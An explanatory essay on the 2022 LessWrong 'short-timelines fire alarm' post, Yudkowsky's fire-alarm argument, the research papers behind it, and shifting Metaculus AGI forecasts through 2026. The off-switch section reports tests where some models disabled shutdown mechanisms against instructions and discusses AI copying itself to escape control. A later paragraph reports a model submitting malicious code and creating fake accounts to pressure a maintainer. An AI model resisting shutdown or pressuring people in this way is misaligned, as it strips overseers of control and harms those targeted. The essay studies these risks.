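# The April 2022 "short-timelines fire alarm" post and the shift toward earlier AGI forecasts

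## What Yudkowsky meant by a fire alarm, and how the post used the idea

In April 2022 "Not Relevant", a pseudonymous user of the web forum LessWrong, asked the leaders of effective altruism to warn that dangerously capable AI might be only a few years away, and to redirect their movement toward persuading AI experts of this. A week of new research results had prompted the post, now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). Other readers were linking to it by 8 April. On 10 April the author withdrew the call, apologised, and left the text up as a record.

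LessWrong is the forum of the rationalist community, a loose group with a long-standing interest in reasoning and in risks from AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and effort available, and it funds much of the work on AI safety. The author never defined "EA leadership", but the phrase seems to mean the funders and heads of organisations who set the movement's priorities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that humans can. A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AGI will arrive, and "short" here means within about ten years.

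Takeoff describes how AI improves once AGI arrives. In a fast takeoff, known in forum slang as "FOOM", AI goes rapidly from roughly human level to far beyond it, usually because AI systems are improving AI systems. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, since AGI could arrive soon and then improve slowly, or arrive late and improve in days. The author at first confused the two and used "fast takeoff" in the post's original title, but agreed when commenters queried it that "short timelines" was the intended meaning.

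The idea of a fire alarm for AGI was older than the 2022 post. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to make advanced AI safe, published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, about why people who suspect that AGI is coming do so little about it. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) promoted the essay by quoting its closing lines, in which Yudkowsky tells readers who feel too unsure to act that they can "either act despite that, or not act". The essay starts with a psychology experiment.

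### The room filling with smoke

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, gave people a questionnaire to fill out in a small room. A few minutes later, according to a textbook account from Central New Mexico Community College, the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as the room filled. By Yudkowsky's account, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students who were with two actors told to look unconcerned responded only 10% of the time. In five of the eight groups made up of three real participants, nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

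If each of three people had a 75% chance of responding and ignored the other two, all three would stay seated only 0.25³ of the time, or about 1.6%, so someone should have got up in nearly every group. Someone got up in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is too large to attribute to luck, and Yudkowsky adds that he had read a number of replications and variations and found the effect "blatant".

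The participants' reasoning is harder to establish. Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone is uneasy but acts calm to avoid looking panicky, and takes other people's calm at face value. According to Katja Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different account, in which people who see others relaxed don't interpret the smoke as dangerous in the first place. The percentages alone don't settle which account is right. The difference matters for the rest of the argument because people who have misjudged the situation need better evidence, while people who fear looking foolish may already have enough.

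Yudkowsky thinks the second group is larger because of how people respond to fire alarms. He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding an actual fire, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would sit and watch the smoke will leave when they hear an alarm. If they had stayed because they thought a fire was unlikely, they should be even more hesitant to leave for the alarm. They leave because the alarm creates common knowledge, which means that everyone hears it, everyone knows that everyone else hears it, and so on. People can then walk out without losing face.

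Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts who ends up doubting this account, gives a numerical example. If you think there is a 5% risk of fire, but your friends might think you put it at 0.01%, you may be less keen to leave than if the whole group had common knowledge of a 1% risk.

### Why AGI gets no bell

Yudkowsky was arguing against waiting for some future event to show that AGI is near and only then starting work on safety, a plan he thought many people were following without stating it. He borrows one reply from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers spotted alien ships due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. But most of the essay disputes the assumption that anyone would recognise the event.

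In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a fission chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty, except to the few people who are close to the answer. People also said fifty years when it was fifty years, so he does not take such an estimate as a sign that the technology is near. Most people judge by how hard the problem seems to them, given average knowledge and current tools, and those tools change quickly. He asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single graduate student today to be able to reproduce in a week anything the whole field could then do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years.

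Yudkowsky's historical examples were chosen because they are surprising, so they cannot show how often experts get timing wrong. An early commenter also saw nothing wrong with the pattern. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up, the expected number of remaining rolls is twenty before every roll, including the last, so a forecaster who says "twenty more" just before the 1 has made no mistake. This makes the experts in the examples less blameworthy, though it helps Fermi less, since 90% confidence that something is impossible is a much stronger claim than not knowing when it will happen. It does not justify waiting for a warning, because if AGI arrives the way the 1 does, forecasts will not shorten first.

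Yudkowsky also doubted that confident long timelines came from any model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two panellists tentatively answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other felt that scores on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50–60% to 80 or 90%. A paper from roughly the next few weeks reached 70%.

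He took a survey by Grace and colleagues as further proof that people were guessing. Machine learning researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years. Another random subset, asked when all occupations would be fully automated, gave 121 years. This evidence is weaker than he made it sound. Commenters pointed out that the second subset had first estimated dates for several particular occupations, so they may have given a later final date to stay consistent with those estimates.

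Yudkowsky thought no achievement would be too impressive to argue with, because every achievement reveals something about the task as well as about AI. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it mostly showed that chess could be played well with methods that did not generalise. Yudkowsky took DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo more seriously, since its methods looked fairly general. Still, he could not say whether it meant AGI within ten years, and someone who did think so had no way of knowing that others would agree. The earliest impressive feats are also a biased sample, because engineers first succeed at tasks whose difficulty everyone had overestimated. Leading scientists say they would be convinced by signs such as seeing how to build AGI with the tools they have, but he expected those signs to appear when AGI was almost finished.

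Yudkowsky therefore predicted that there will be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI". The prediction is about agreement and implies little about when AGI will arrive. One early reader, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did and disputed several of his arguments at length, ultimately did not disagree about the alarm. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who rejects much else in Yudkowsky's outlook, partly agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in June 2022. He expected no strong consensus until AI systems already posed a meaningful existential risk each year, and thought there would not necessarily be an alarm, a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's that there will be none.

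The essay ends with a test for readers who put a 50% chance on AGI within N years but feel too uncertain to act. Yudkowsky asks them to imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees that some policy P is the right response. If acting then feels easier, their hesitation wasn't really about N. He sees no use in waiting for that agreement, because it will probably not come, or will come when P is no longer neglected and the help is late. He recommends that people who insist on starting later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can for aligning AGI, and publish it even though it isn't good enough.

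### Grace's reply

Grace agreed with about half of the essay. She disagreed with its theory of alarms, which she thinks is wrong about fires and therefore a poor guide to AI. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant sitting among actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and responded readily when a person in a vest told them to go. She also gathered a month's worth of tweets about people ignoring alarms, but these are thin evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond fire alarms* noted that some of the alarms may have been drills, or so frequent that they were little indication of fire.

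The idea that fire alarms create common knowledge also has a logical problem, because common knowledge is fragile. Someone who knows that people sometimes scoff at alarms cannot infer, on hearing one, that everyone nearby regards leaving as normal. So if alarms sometimes fail to produce common knowledge, it is hard to see how they ever produce it.

Grace guesses that alarms get people out in several ordinary ways. They wake sleepers, make unbearable noise, and give nervous people a reason to cite for leaving besides smelling smoke. In dormitories and schools, an authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave, so anyone who stays will have to argue with the people in charge. Most of these effects come in degrees, and she thinks concern about a danger usually does too. Worry about recombinant DNA, for example, began with a few scientists and grew without any alarm, despite opposition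 from colleagues, until the Asilomar conference. Her advice is therefore milder than Yudkowsky's. She suggests that people keep reading the evidence, correct for the social pressure to seem relaxed, and not leap into action merely because no alarm is coming.

Grace's view on whether AGI will have a fire alarm is close to Yudkowsky's. She calls herself agnostic, but she too finds it hard to see a development in AI producing common knowledge, since developments worry some people and not others. Her historical cases are decent evidence that concern can build without a single dramatic signal, but they don't show that it builds fast enough, and she concedes that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

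### An alarm that somebody pulls

Grace's observation that people build fire alarms bears directly on the 2022 post. A report that Stephen Hawking considers AI a problem, she writes, is arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because someone else has taken responsibility for judging the danger.

Yudkowsky had argued that no event in AI would serve as the signal, and the post's author, "Not Relevant", was asking people to supply one. "Who, in practice, pulls the EA-world fire alarm?" they wrote, and suggested Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It is unclear whether they had the 2017 essay in mind. The post uses the term without naming the essay or visibly linking to it. LessWrong's list of pages that link to the essay includes comments from that month but not this post, and a commenter was surprised that nobody had mentioned the essay. The phrase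 may simply have been common on the forum by then.

In the comments, the author narrowed the post's purpose, telling one critic that it was not really meant to persuade doubters but "more to serve as a coordination mechanism" for people who already found the forecast believable. That is a smaller and more feasible job than the one Yudkowsky gave an alarm, which gets the unconvinced out of the building along with everyone else. Grace counts even common knowledge among five people as useful. But readers of a public thread see disagreement as readily as support. One commenter noted that 124 votes had produced a score of 117, when the score would normally be about double the number of votes, and another put the chance that a fast takeoff was under way below 1%.

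An announcement by Karnofsky might have worked better as a fire alarm, at least inside EA, where everyone would have heard it and known that the others had. A researcher dropping a slow project for an urgent one could have cited the funder instead of defending a personal hunch, and money would probably have followed. In a later EA Forum post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a critic charges that Open Philanthropy's long timelines, which as late as 2020 centred on an estimate with a median about thirty years away, "were in control of funding". The critic offered this as a belief for others to check, so it is only an accusation. If it is even partly right, though, a funder's view can influence what a field works on whether or not anyone agrees about AGI.

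The comparison with a fire alarm is much weaker outside EA. The author hoped to get the signal to nearly all the major AI labs in the United States, Britain and China, but researchers there had no particular reason to take direction from an EA grantmaker. People also wouldn't have known how to respond to the signal, whereas people who hear a fire alarm know to leave the building. In Yudkowsky's terms, the post offered an N without an agreed P. The author did propose advocacy among experts and limits on computing power, but a commenter who spent time around EA leadership objected that the post contained no plan.

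An authority may not know any more than its audience, either. Grace imagines a university that periodically orders its researchers to drop everything and work on AI risk, and sees no reason to expect its timing to be better than that of random people. The author was partly aware of the problem, since they asked whom Karnofsky relied on for evidence. Another commenter raised a conflict of interest by noting that Karnofsky's wife was president of the AI company Anthropic. A building can tolerate a badly calibrated fire alarm because a false one takes only a few minutes of its occupants' time, but a movement that redirected its staff and money on a false alarm would lose much more.

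So the case still depended on the evidence. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), quoted the post and its retraction and asked which signals people should watch for. The post's author had pointed to the past week's papers. Yudkowsky had described a similar scenario in 2017, in which a sudden flood of papers showed AI meeting frightening cognitive challenges at a growing pace, until even some sceptics suggested that AGI might be fifteen years away. He called the scenario implausibly specific and expected people to keep disagreeing in the middle of it.

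## From four research results to a forecast of three to seven years

The author's evidence was a list of links to AI results from the first week of April 2022. The first link went to Google's announcement of PaLM, a very large language model. Two others went to tweets from Karol Hausman and Andy Zeng. Hausman is a corresponding author of the SayCan paper, which describes a robot-control system. Zeng is the first author of the Socratic Models paper, which describes a way of combining AI models. Both papers came out that month, so the tweets almost certainly announced them. Marginal Revolution's copy of the list also links to OpenAI's page for the image generator DALL-E 2.

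The author thought the four results were most of the parts needed to build an agent that could make long plans and carry them out, though none of them was such an agent.

### The four results

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced a model with 540 billion parameters and reported results on hundreds of language tasks. On most of them, PaLM set a new record for "few-shot" prompting, in which the user shows the model a handful of examples and does no further training. Larger versions of the model performed better and showed new abilities. One commenter on the post was struck by PaLM's ability to handle jokes, because following a joke often means keeping track of someone's mistaken beliefs about the world.

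A model like PaLM only produces text, which may be useless to a robot. Asked to help with a spilled drink, it might suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by giving the robot a fixed list of short skills, such as "pick up the sponge". At each step, the language model estimates how likely each skill is to be the right next one, and a separately trained function estimates how likely the robot is to complete it from where it is. The system, called SayCan, multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, adds that skill to the prompt and repeats until the best next step is "done".

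The team tried 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen. With an older language model, FLAN, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 70% of the time and the robot completed the task 61% of the time. With PaLM the figures were 84% and 74%, though these probably came out after the post, since a LessWrong user was sharing the pairing as news in August. In a real kitchen, completion fell to 60%, and on long tasks it was 47% in both places. The improvement from using a better language model supports the author's case more than any single score does, and Ahn and colleagues believed nobody had seen a robot improve this way before.

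*Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) combined models trained on different kinds of data by having them exchange text, with no further training. In one demonstration, a vision model and a language model turned a first-person video into a written log of the day. The language model could then answer questions such as why the wearer had gone to the front porch (to receive a package). In matching videos to captions, the system ranked the right caption first 44.7% of the time, against about 40% for the best earlier method that had not been trained on the task. It did less well at captioning images, scoring 44.5 on a standard measure of agreement with human captions. That was well above the 18.0 of a comparable earlier system but far below the 152.4 of one trained for captioning. People had to script the exchanges between the models, and its robot demonstration took place in simulation.

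DALL-E 2 had the least to do with agents. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which one network turns a caption into a numerical summary of an image and another turns that summary into a picture. DALL-E 2's images were statistically closer to real photographs than those of GLIDE, OpenAI's earlier system (a distance of 10.39 against 12.24). Human judges found DALL-E 2's output more varied in 70.5% of comparisons but thought GLIDE's very slightly more realistic. DALL-E 2 often mixed up the colours when asked for a red cube on top of a blue one, and it struggled to spell the words on a sign.

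### More from the same computing power

DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model from late March, was not on the list. It bears on the forecast more directly than DALL-E 2 does, because the author expected much of the remaining progress to come from growth in computing power. Labs had been following a 2020 result which implied that, with ten times the computing power, they should make a model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) used results from over 400 trained models to conclude that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, which works out at about 3.2 times each.

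The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled prediction error as E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the error that no model can remove, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Labs had focused almost entirely on shrinking the second term by building larger models. DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It used the same computing power to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

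*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, and stresses that it minimises error only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more data, which is cheaper to run. Chinchilla supported shorter timelines because it meant that labs had been wasting computing power and could build better models without using more. But by Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate, a trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens, fifteen times what Chinchilla had used, so a shortage of data could slow progress.

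### From the parts to a date

When a commenter asked what was so surprising about the papers, the author replied that they contained a large part of what one would need for something like AlphaGo in the real world. Pressed for details, the author called the matter "a bit of an infohazard", meaning that spreading the information could do harm, and gave only a hint. The author suggested thinking of the pieces needed to build EfficientZero with language as its internal representation, and asking which of them had not been shown to basically work in the past week.

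EfficientZero is a game-playing program that Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. After two hours of play per game, its mean score across a set of Atari games was 194.3% of a human's, and its median was 109.0%. An earlier program, DQN, had needed about 500 times as much data for similar results. EfficientZero condenses the screen into an internal state made of numbers, predicts how each possible action would change that state, and searches through imagined futures before it moves. The post's author apparently meant to replace the numbers with a description in words, so that a language model could do much of the predicting and planning.

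They never spelled out how the parts would correspond, but the papers suggest a likely version.

| Part of EfficientZero | Nearest counterpart in April 2022 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Turning observations into a state | The written log in Socratic Models | Visual detail that never reached the log |
| Predicting what follows an action | A language model continuing the log | The demonstration guessed at a typical day, with no choice of actions |
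| Proposing actions | The language model in SayCan | Anything outside the robot's list of skills |
| Judging how good a position is | SayCan's estimates of success | These covered the next skill and not the whole plan |
| Searching ahead | None | SayCan picks one step at a time |

The empty row is a serious gap, since search was central to AlphaGo. One commenter pointed out that DeepMind had to program the search in because the networks of the time did not learn to search on their own. The same commenter was fairly confident that making models bigger would not lead to AGI.

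The author did not expect the parts to work together straight away. They put the chance of success at more than 30% after "not-that-much creative iteration", perhaps five years of parallel research. They thought the result would be something like a dog without the control of a body, and that it was very hard to predict what another thousandfold increase in scale would add. If all five parts had to work and each independently had an 80% chance, the chance of all five working would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The estimate therefore requires considerable confidence in every part, including the one for which there was no evidence that week. The author could reply that the parts are not independent, since a better language model improves several at once, as PaLM did for SayCan.

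The same point weakens the evidence, though, because the week's four results were partly connected. Three came from Google, and three people worked on both SayCan and Socratic Models. Commenters also suspected that the timing was related to conferences. One found no major deadline to explain it, but noted that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, were opening that week.

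The author changed the forecast under questioning. A commenter quoted an early version in which the author thought it "quite likely that we are now in a fast takeoff", with two to five years until AGI. The revision gave a probability of more than 30% that there were three to seven years until AI systems reached "extremely dangerous levels of capability". It replaced "quite likely" with a number and moved the dates back, which made the claim easier to check. But it also replaced AGI, which is already hard to define, with a level of danger that the author did not define. In the retraction, the author still stood by their probabilities for roughly human-level AI.

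### Data, human text and surprise

One critic, who put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 10%, agreed that PaLM meant faster progress in language but doubted that this would carry over to areas where data is scarce. The SayCan results lend some support to this doubt. When the team added skills for handling drawers, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

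Another commenter thought the systems drew their intelligence from human writing and would not gain skills that humans lacked. The author conceded much of this, writing that learning a wholly new skill without data was about as hard as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward), which still didn't really work. They agreed that the papers were better evidence for AGI than for a fast takeoff, and wondered whether such a simple route to AGI made a rapid jump beyond it less likely. But they argued that large clusters of AIs as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann could still do "civilization-ending damage". This is a good argument that AI could be dangerous, because it doesn't require AI to exceed the best humans, but it gives less reason to think the systems would reach that level by 2029.

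A different objection was that the week's progress was no surprise. An AI professor in the thread suggested that people who had been trying to forecast the field would find the results less startling, so existing forecasts might already have allowed for them in part. Another commenter, who worked in machine learning and put 80% probability on AGI arriving in two to fifteen years, said the news only reinforced this view. However, AGI forecasts on the platform Metaculus did shift to earlier dates that month, and Chinchilla beat earlier predictions for the MMLU benchmark. In 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6%, more than a year ahead of that forecast, though one benchmark can't settle the matter.

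### The off-switch

The papers bear on when powerful agents might arrive. The author argued separately that such agents would be dangerous, starting from the claim that nobody knows how to build an AI that pursues goals without also preventing people from turning it off. For most goals, taken literally, staying on is the best strategy, because a system that is off is unlikely to achieve anything. If it has internet access, it will copy itself widely, and people will no longer be able to turn it off. Engineers normally get complex machines right by trial and error, which they can't do with a machine they can't stop, so they would have to specify its goal perfectly the first time. The author added that most AI researchers did not believe in AGI and so had not thought about any of this, which made it very likely that someone would build such a system anyway. The author offered $1,000 for any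 objection that nobody had already refuted.

The weakest step is the claim about literal goals. The author wrote that taking a goal literally is "the only thing computers know how to do", but language models are useful largely because they cope with loosely worded requests. One commenter suggested using this ability by training a model on statements saying, for example, that it should turn off when authorised humans want it to. Someone else objected that the word "should" in a training text doesn't affect what a system is optimising for. The author thought the idea worth pursuing, but said it could fail if a developer later trained the same model by reinforcement learning, because the words would then lose their meaning. Companies have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training language models.

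Another commenter said that the off-switch problem had not yet appeared in any AI. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, has a goal in some sense and does not resist being turned off, and the commenter saw no reason why a much stronger version would. The best reply in the thread concerned MuZero, the program on which Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero. AlphaZero plans inside a simulator that contains only the rules of the game, not interruptions. MuZero learns its environment from experience, which can include interrupted games. Deleting those games from the training data might not help. The program could still come to avoid positions that lead to interruption, because it has never seen what follows them.

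This was a thought experiment in 2022, but researchers have since run tests. In 2025 and 2026 they gave language models tasks on a computer and let them discover that a shutdown would come before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism in some runs, occasionally even after an explicit instruction to allow it. Others complied nearly every time, and changes in wording shifted the rates considerably. The models that resisted apparently did so to finish the task, which is the reason the author gave. The tests do not support the stronger claim that any AI with goals will do this. People could also still stop the systems tested, and developers routinely switch off and retrain their models, which is the trial and error that the author thought would be impossible.

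### The window in December 2026

Three to seven years after the post is April 2025 to April 2029, a period that began 20 months ago and ends in 28 months. Whether the forecast has already come true depends on what "extremely dangerous" means.

If it means that an AI system could do grave damage in the wrong hands, the condition is probably met. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test conditions favored the models in some ways, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, OpenAI rates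 both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute thinks its result supports that rating.

The same result largely fulfils the post's more modest prediction of an "agentic system capable of long-term decision-making", at least for work on a computer. The author was also partly right about how such a system would be built. Current agents are built around language models and reason in words, although reinforcement learning has contributed more to them than the kind of tree search EfficientZero uses.

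The first version forecast AGI, which has not clearly arrived. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. An AI that could do roughly all human cognitive work would not fail at more than half of these tasks. The original window of two to five years closes in April 2027, which leaves little time. One commenter proposed testing the claim that the world was already in a fast takeoff by asking whether AI was substantially speeding up AI progress. The claim failed that test in 2022, but OpenAI's figures suggest that this speedup has at least begun.

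No AI has escaped human control in the way the off-switch argument describes. The nearest case is probably a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The lack of such an escape doesn't count against the forecast, because the post's author told a sceptic in the comments that they had not argued that something bad would happen within seven years.

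The fairest way to judge the author's forecast of just over 30% is to compare it with that of a commenter who gave the same three-to-seven-year claim about a 10% chance. If the claim comes true, the author will have given it about three times the probability that the commenter did. That would be modest evidence that the author had the better model of AI progress, but it wouldn't vindicate the forecast by itself. If the claim refers to AGI and AGI has not arrived by April 2029, the commenter will have made the better forecast, but only by a ratio of about 0.9 to 0.7.

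## How the Metaculus forecasts moved, and the bet against the post

On 12 April 2022, two days after the author withdrew the post, Leong (2022) reported on the EA Forum, in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, that Metaculus forecasters now expected the first AGI in 2036. Metaculus users forecast events by entering probabilities, and earn scores instead of money. Leong attributed the drop to recent papers and linked to the four that the post had listed. The new forecast is weak evidence for the post's view, because the forecasters probably didn't reach that view independently and the question they were answering wasn't quite about AGI.

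### Two questions about "general" AI

Metaculus has two questions with nearly the same name. One, open since January 2020, asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced. The other dates from August 2020 and leaves out "weakly". Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria of the weak question, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* quotes those of the general one. (Manifold is a site where people bet on such questions, mostly with play money.)

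| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
| Problem solving | Beat 75% of students on the SAT maths section, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, at the first attempt |
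| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

Both questions require a single system to do all four tasks. It must be integrated enough to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, so four specialised programs bundled together would not count. One of Leong's readers warned that AI had almost solved the weak question's tasks already, and that a system could pass them all and still be unable to automate all human work.

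Metaculus describes its "community prediction" as a median of users' forecasts weighted by recency. The weighting helps the figure respond to news, but it also gives newcomers a lot of influence. For example, if five people forecast 2032, 2038, 2042, 2048 and 2060, the median is 2042. If two more people then forecast 2030 and 2033, the plain median falls to 2038. If the two new forecasts count double, the weighted median is 2033, nine years earlier than the original figure, even though none of the first five people changed their mind.

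Metaculus's actual weights are more gradual than this. A commenter on the post gave a rule of thumb that a question with n forecasters shifts substantially after about √n new predictions. The question had 298 forecasters that week, so by that rule 17 or 18 new predictions would be enough to shift it substantially.

### The fall of 2022

People who quoted the figures that spring often just said "AGI", but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, names the weak question and gives 2033 for it. The other figures almost certainly refer to the weak question too. Leong's readers described its criteria and counted between 284 and 354 forecasters over the month, which fits the 298 on the post's thread. The readings in New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) begin the day after Alexander's and continue from the same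 level.

| Date of reading | Community prediction | Years away | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 | Comment on Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | about 25 | Comment on Leong |
| Early April 2022 | 2043, then 2039 within a week | 21, then 17 | Comment on the post |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | 11 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | 6½ | New Savanna |
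| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | 5 | New Savanna |

So April's fall roughly halved the remaining time, but it also took the forecast back to about where it had been in 2020.

Alexander linked the fall to the news of PaLM, Chinchilla and DALL-E 2. Forecasters had reason to revise their views that year. Chinchilla had beaten the 2021 forecasts for MMLU, and *AI forecasting two years in*, by the person who commissioned those forecasts, recalls that experts had underestimated progress too. Still, Alexander found the size of the move odd. He could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the past decade, and they had not each halved the time left until AGI.

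Some of the movement also came before the news. The weak question had already moved from 2047 to 2043 by the start of the post's week. On the general question, a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* saw dates drifting later throughout 2021, then reversing sharply around December, months before PaLM, and could not explain it. Others replied that the data was too noisy to date the reversal to a particular month, which seems right. Still, the earlier movement makes it hard to attribute the whole fall to one week's papers.

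New forecasters could account for much of the drop. The economist Basil Halperin, commenting on Leong's post, asked whether existing forecasters had moved or people with shorter timelines had joined. He found that the number of forecasters had risen by a quarter in a month, from 284 to 354. Even if all 70 newcomers had picked earlier dates than everyone else, an unweighted median would have fallen only to about the 38th percentile of the existing forecasts. A median that gave recent forecasts more weight could have fallen much further. The count isn't enough to determine how much of the drop came from newcomers, but with so many of them, the drop isn't good evidence that the original 284 forecasters changed their minds.

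Alexander also worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it rather than because of their own evidence. Many of the AI forecasters on Metaculus read LessWrong, and an earlier debate there between Yudkowsky and Christiano had moved the forecast on a related question by a few percent. At the start of April, Yudkowsky had published a very pessimistic post, "Death With Dignity". It contained nothing new about timelines, but Alexander thought its emotional framing had affected people more than usual, and he counted himself among the "kind of panicky". Leong's use of the fire alarm post's reading list is a small example of how the same evidence could circulate in the community and be mistaken for independent confirmation.

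But the forecast kept falling, to 2029 by June and 2027 by December. If panic had been the main cause, it should have recovered once people calmed down. Its day-to-day movements deserve less attention, since New Savanna's author saw the date move from November to June 2032 in under three hours on 19 April. It seems most likely that crowding made the April drop faster than the news justified, but that forecasters would have moved to earlier dates anyway.

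In December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026, which is now less than a week away. By late October 2026, the forecast had moved to 3 September 2027, within two months of the December 2022 forecast. Over those nearly four years, the expected wait shortened almost entirely because time passed.

The Metaculus question probably remains unresolved for reasons other than AI's abilities. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick judged in February that AI had met three of the four criteria and that only the Atari game was left. His examples were three different models, but the question requires a single system. Still, a lab has little to gain from teaching its best model to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the median may now largely reflect when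 forecasters expect somebody to try.

The median on the general question has moved more. It was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 that October, and November 2030 in late October 2026. The latest figure, on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is 15 April 2030.

### Researchers and panels

Surveys are a useful check on Metaculus because they don't depend on who chooses to forecast there. AI Impacts finished a survey of machine learning researchers in the summer of 2022, after the April papers. *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) shares Grace's summary, in which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task within 37 years, or by 2059. The equivalent date in the 2016 survey was 2061, so it had barely moved while the Metaculus forecast swung by 15 years and back. The 2059 figure also leaves out answers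 about the full automation of labour, which had produced much later dates in 2016. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, the date had moved to 2047.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a more recent panel made in April and May 2026. Panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts gave 2050, and the superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

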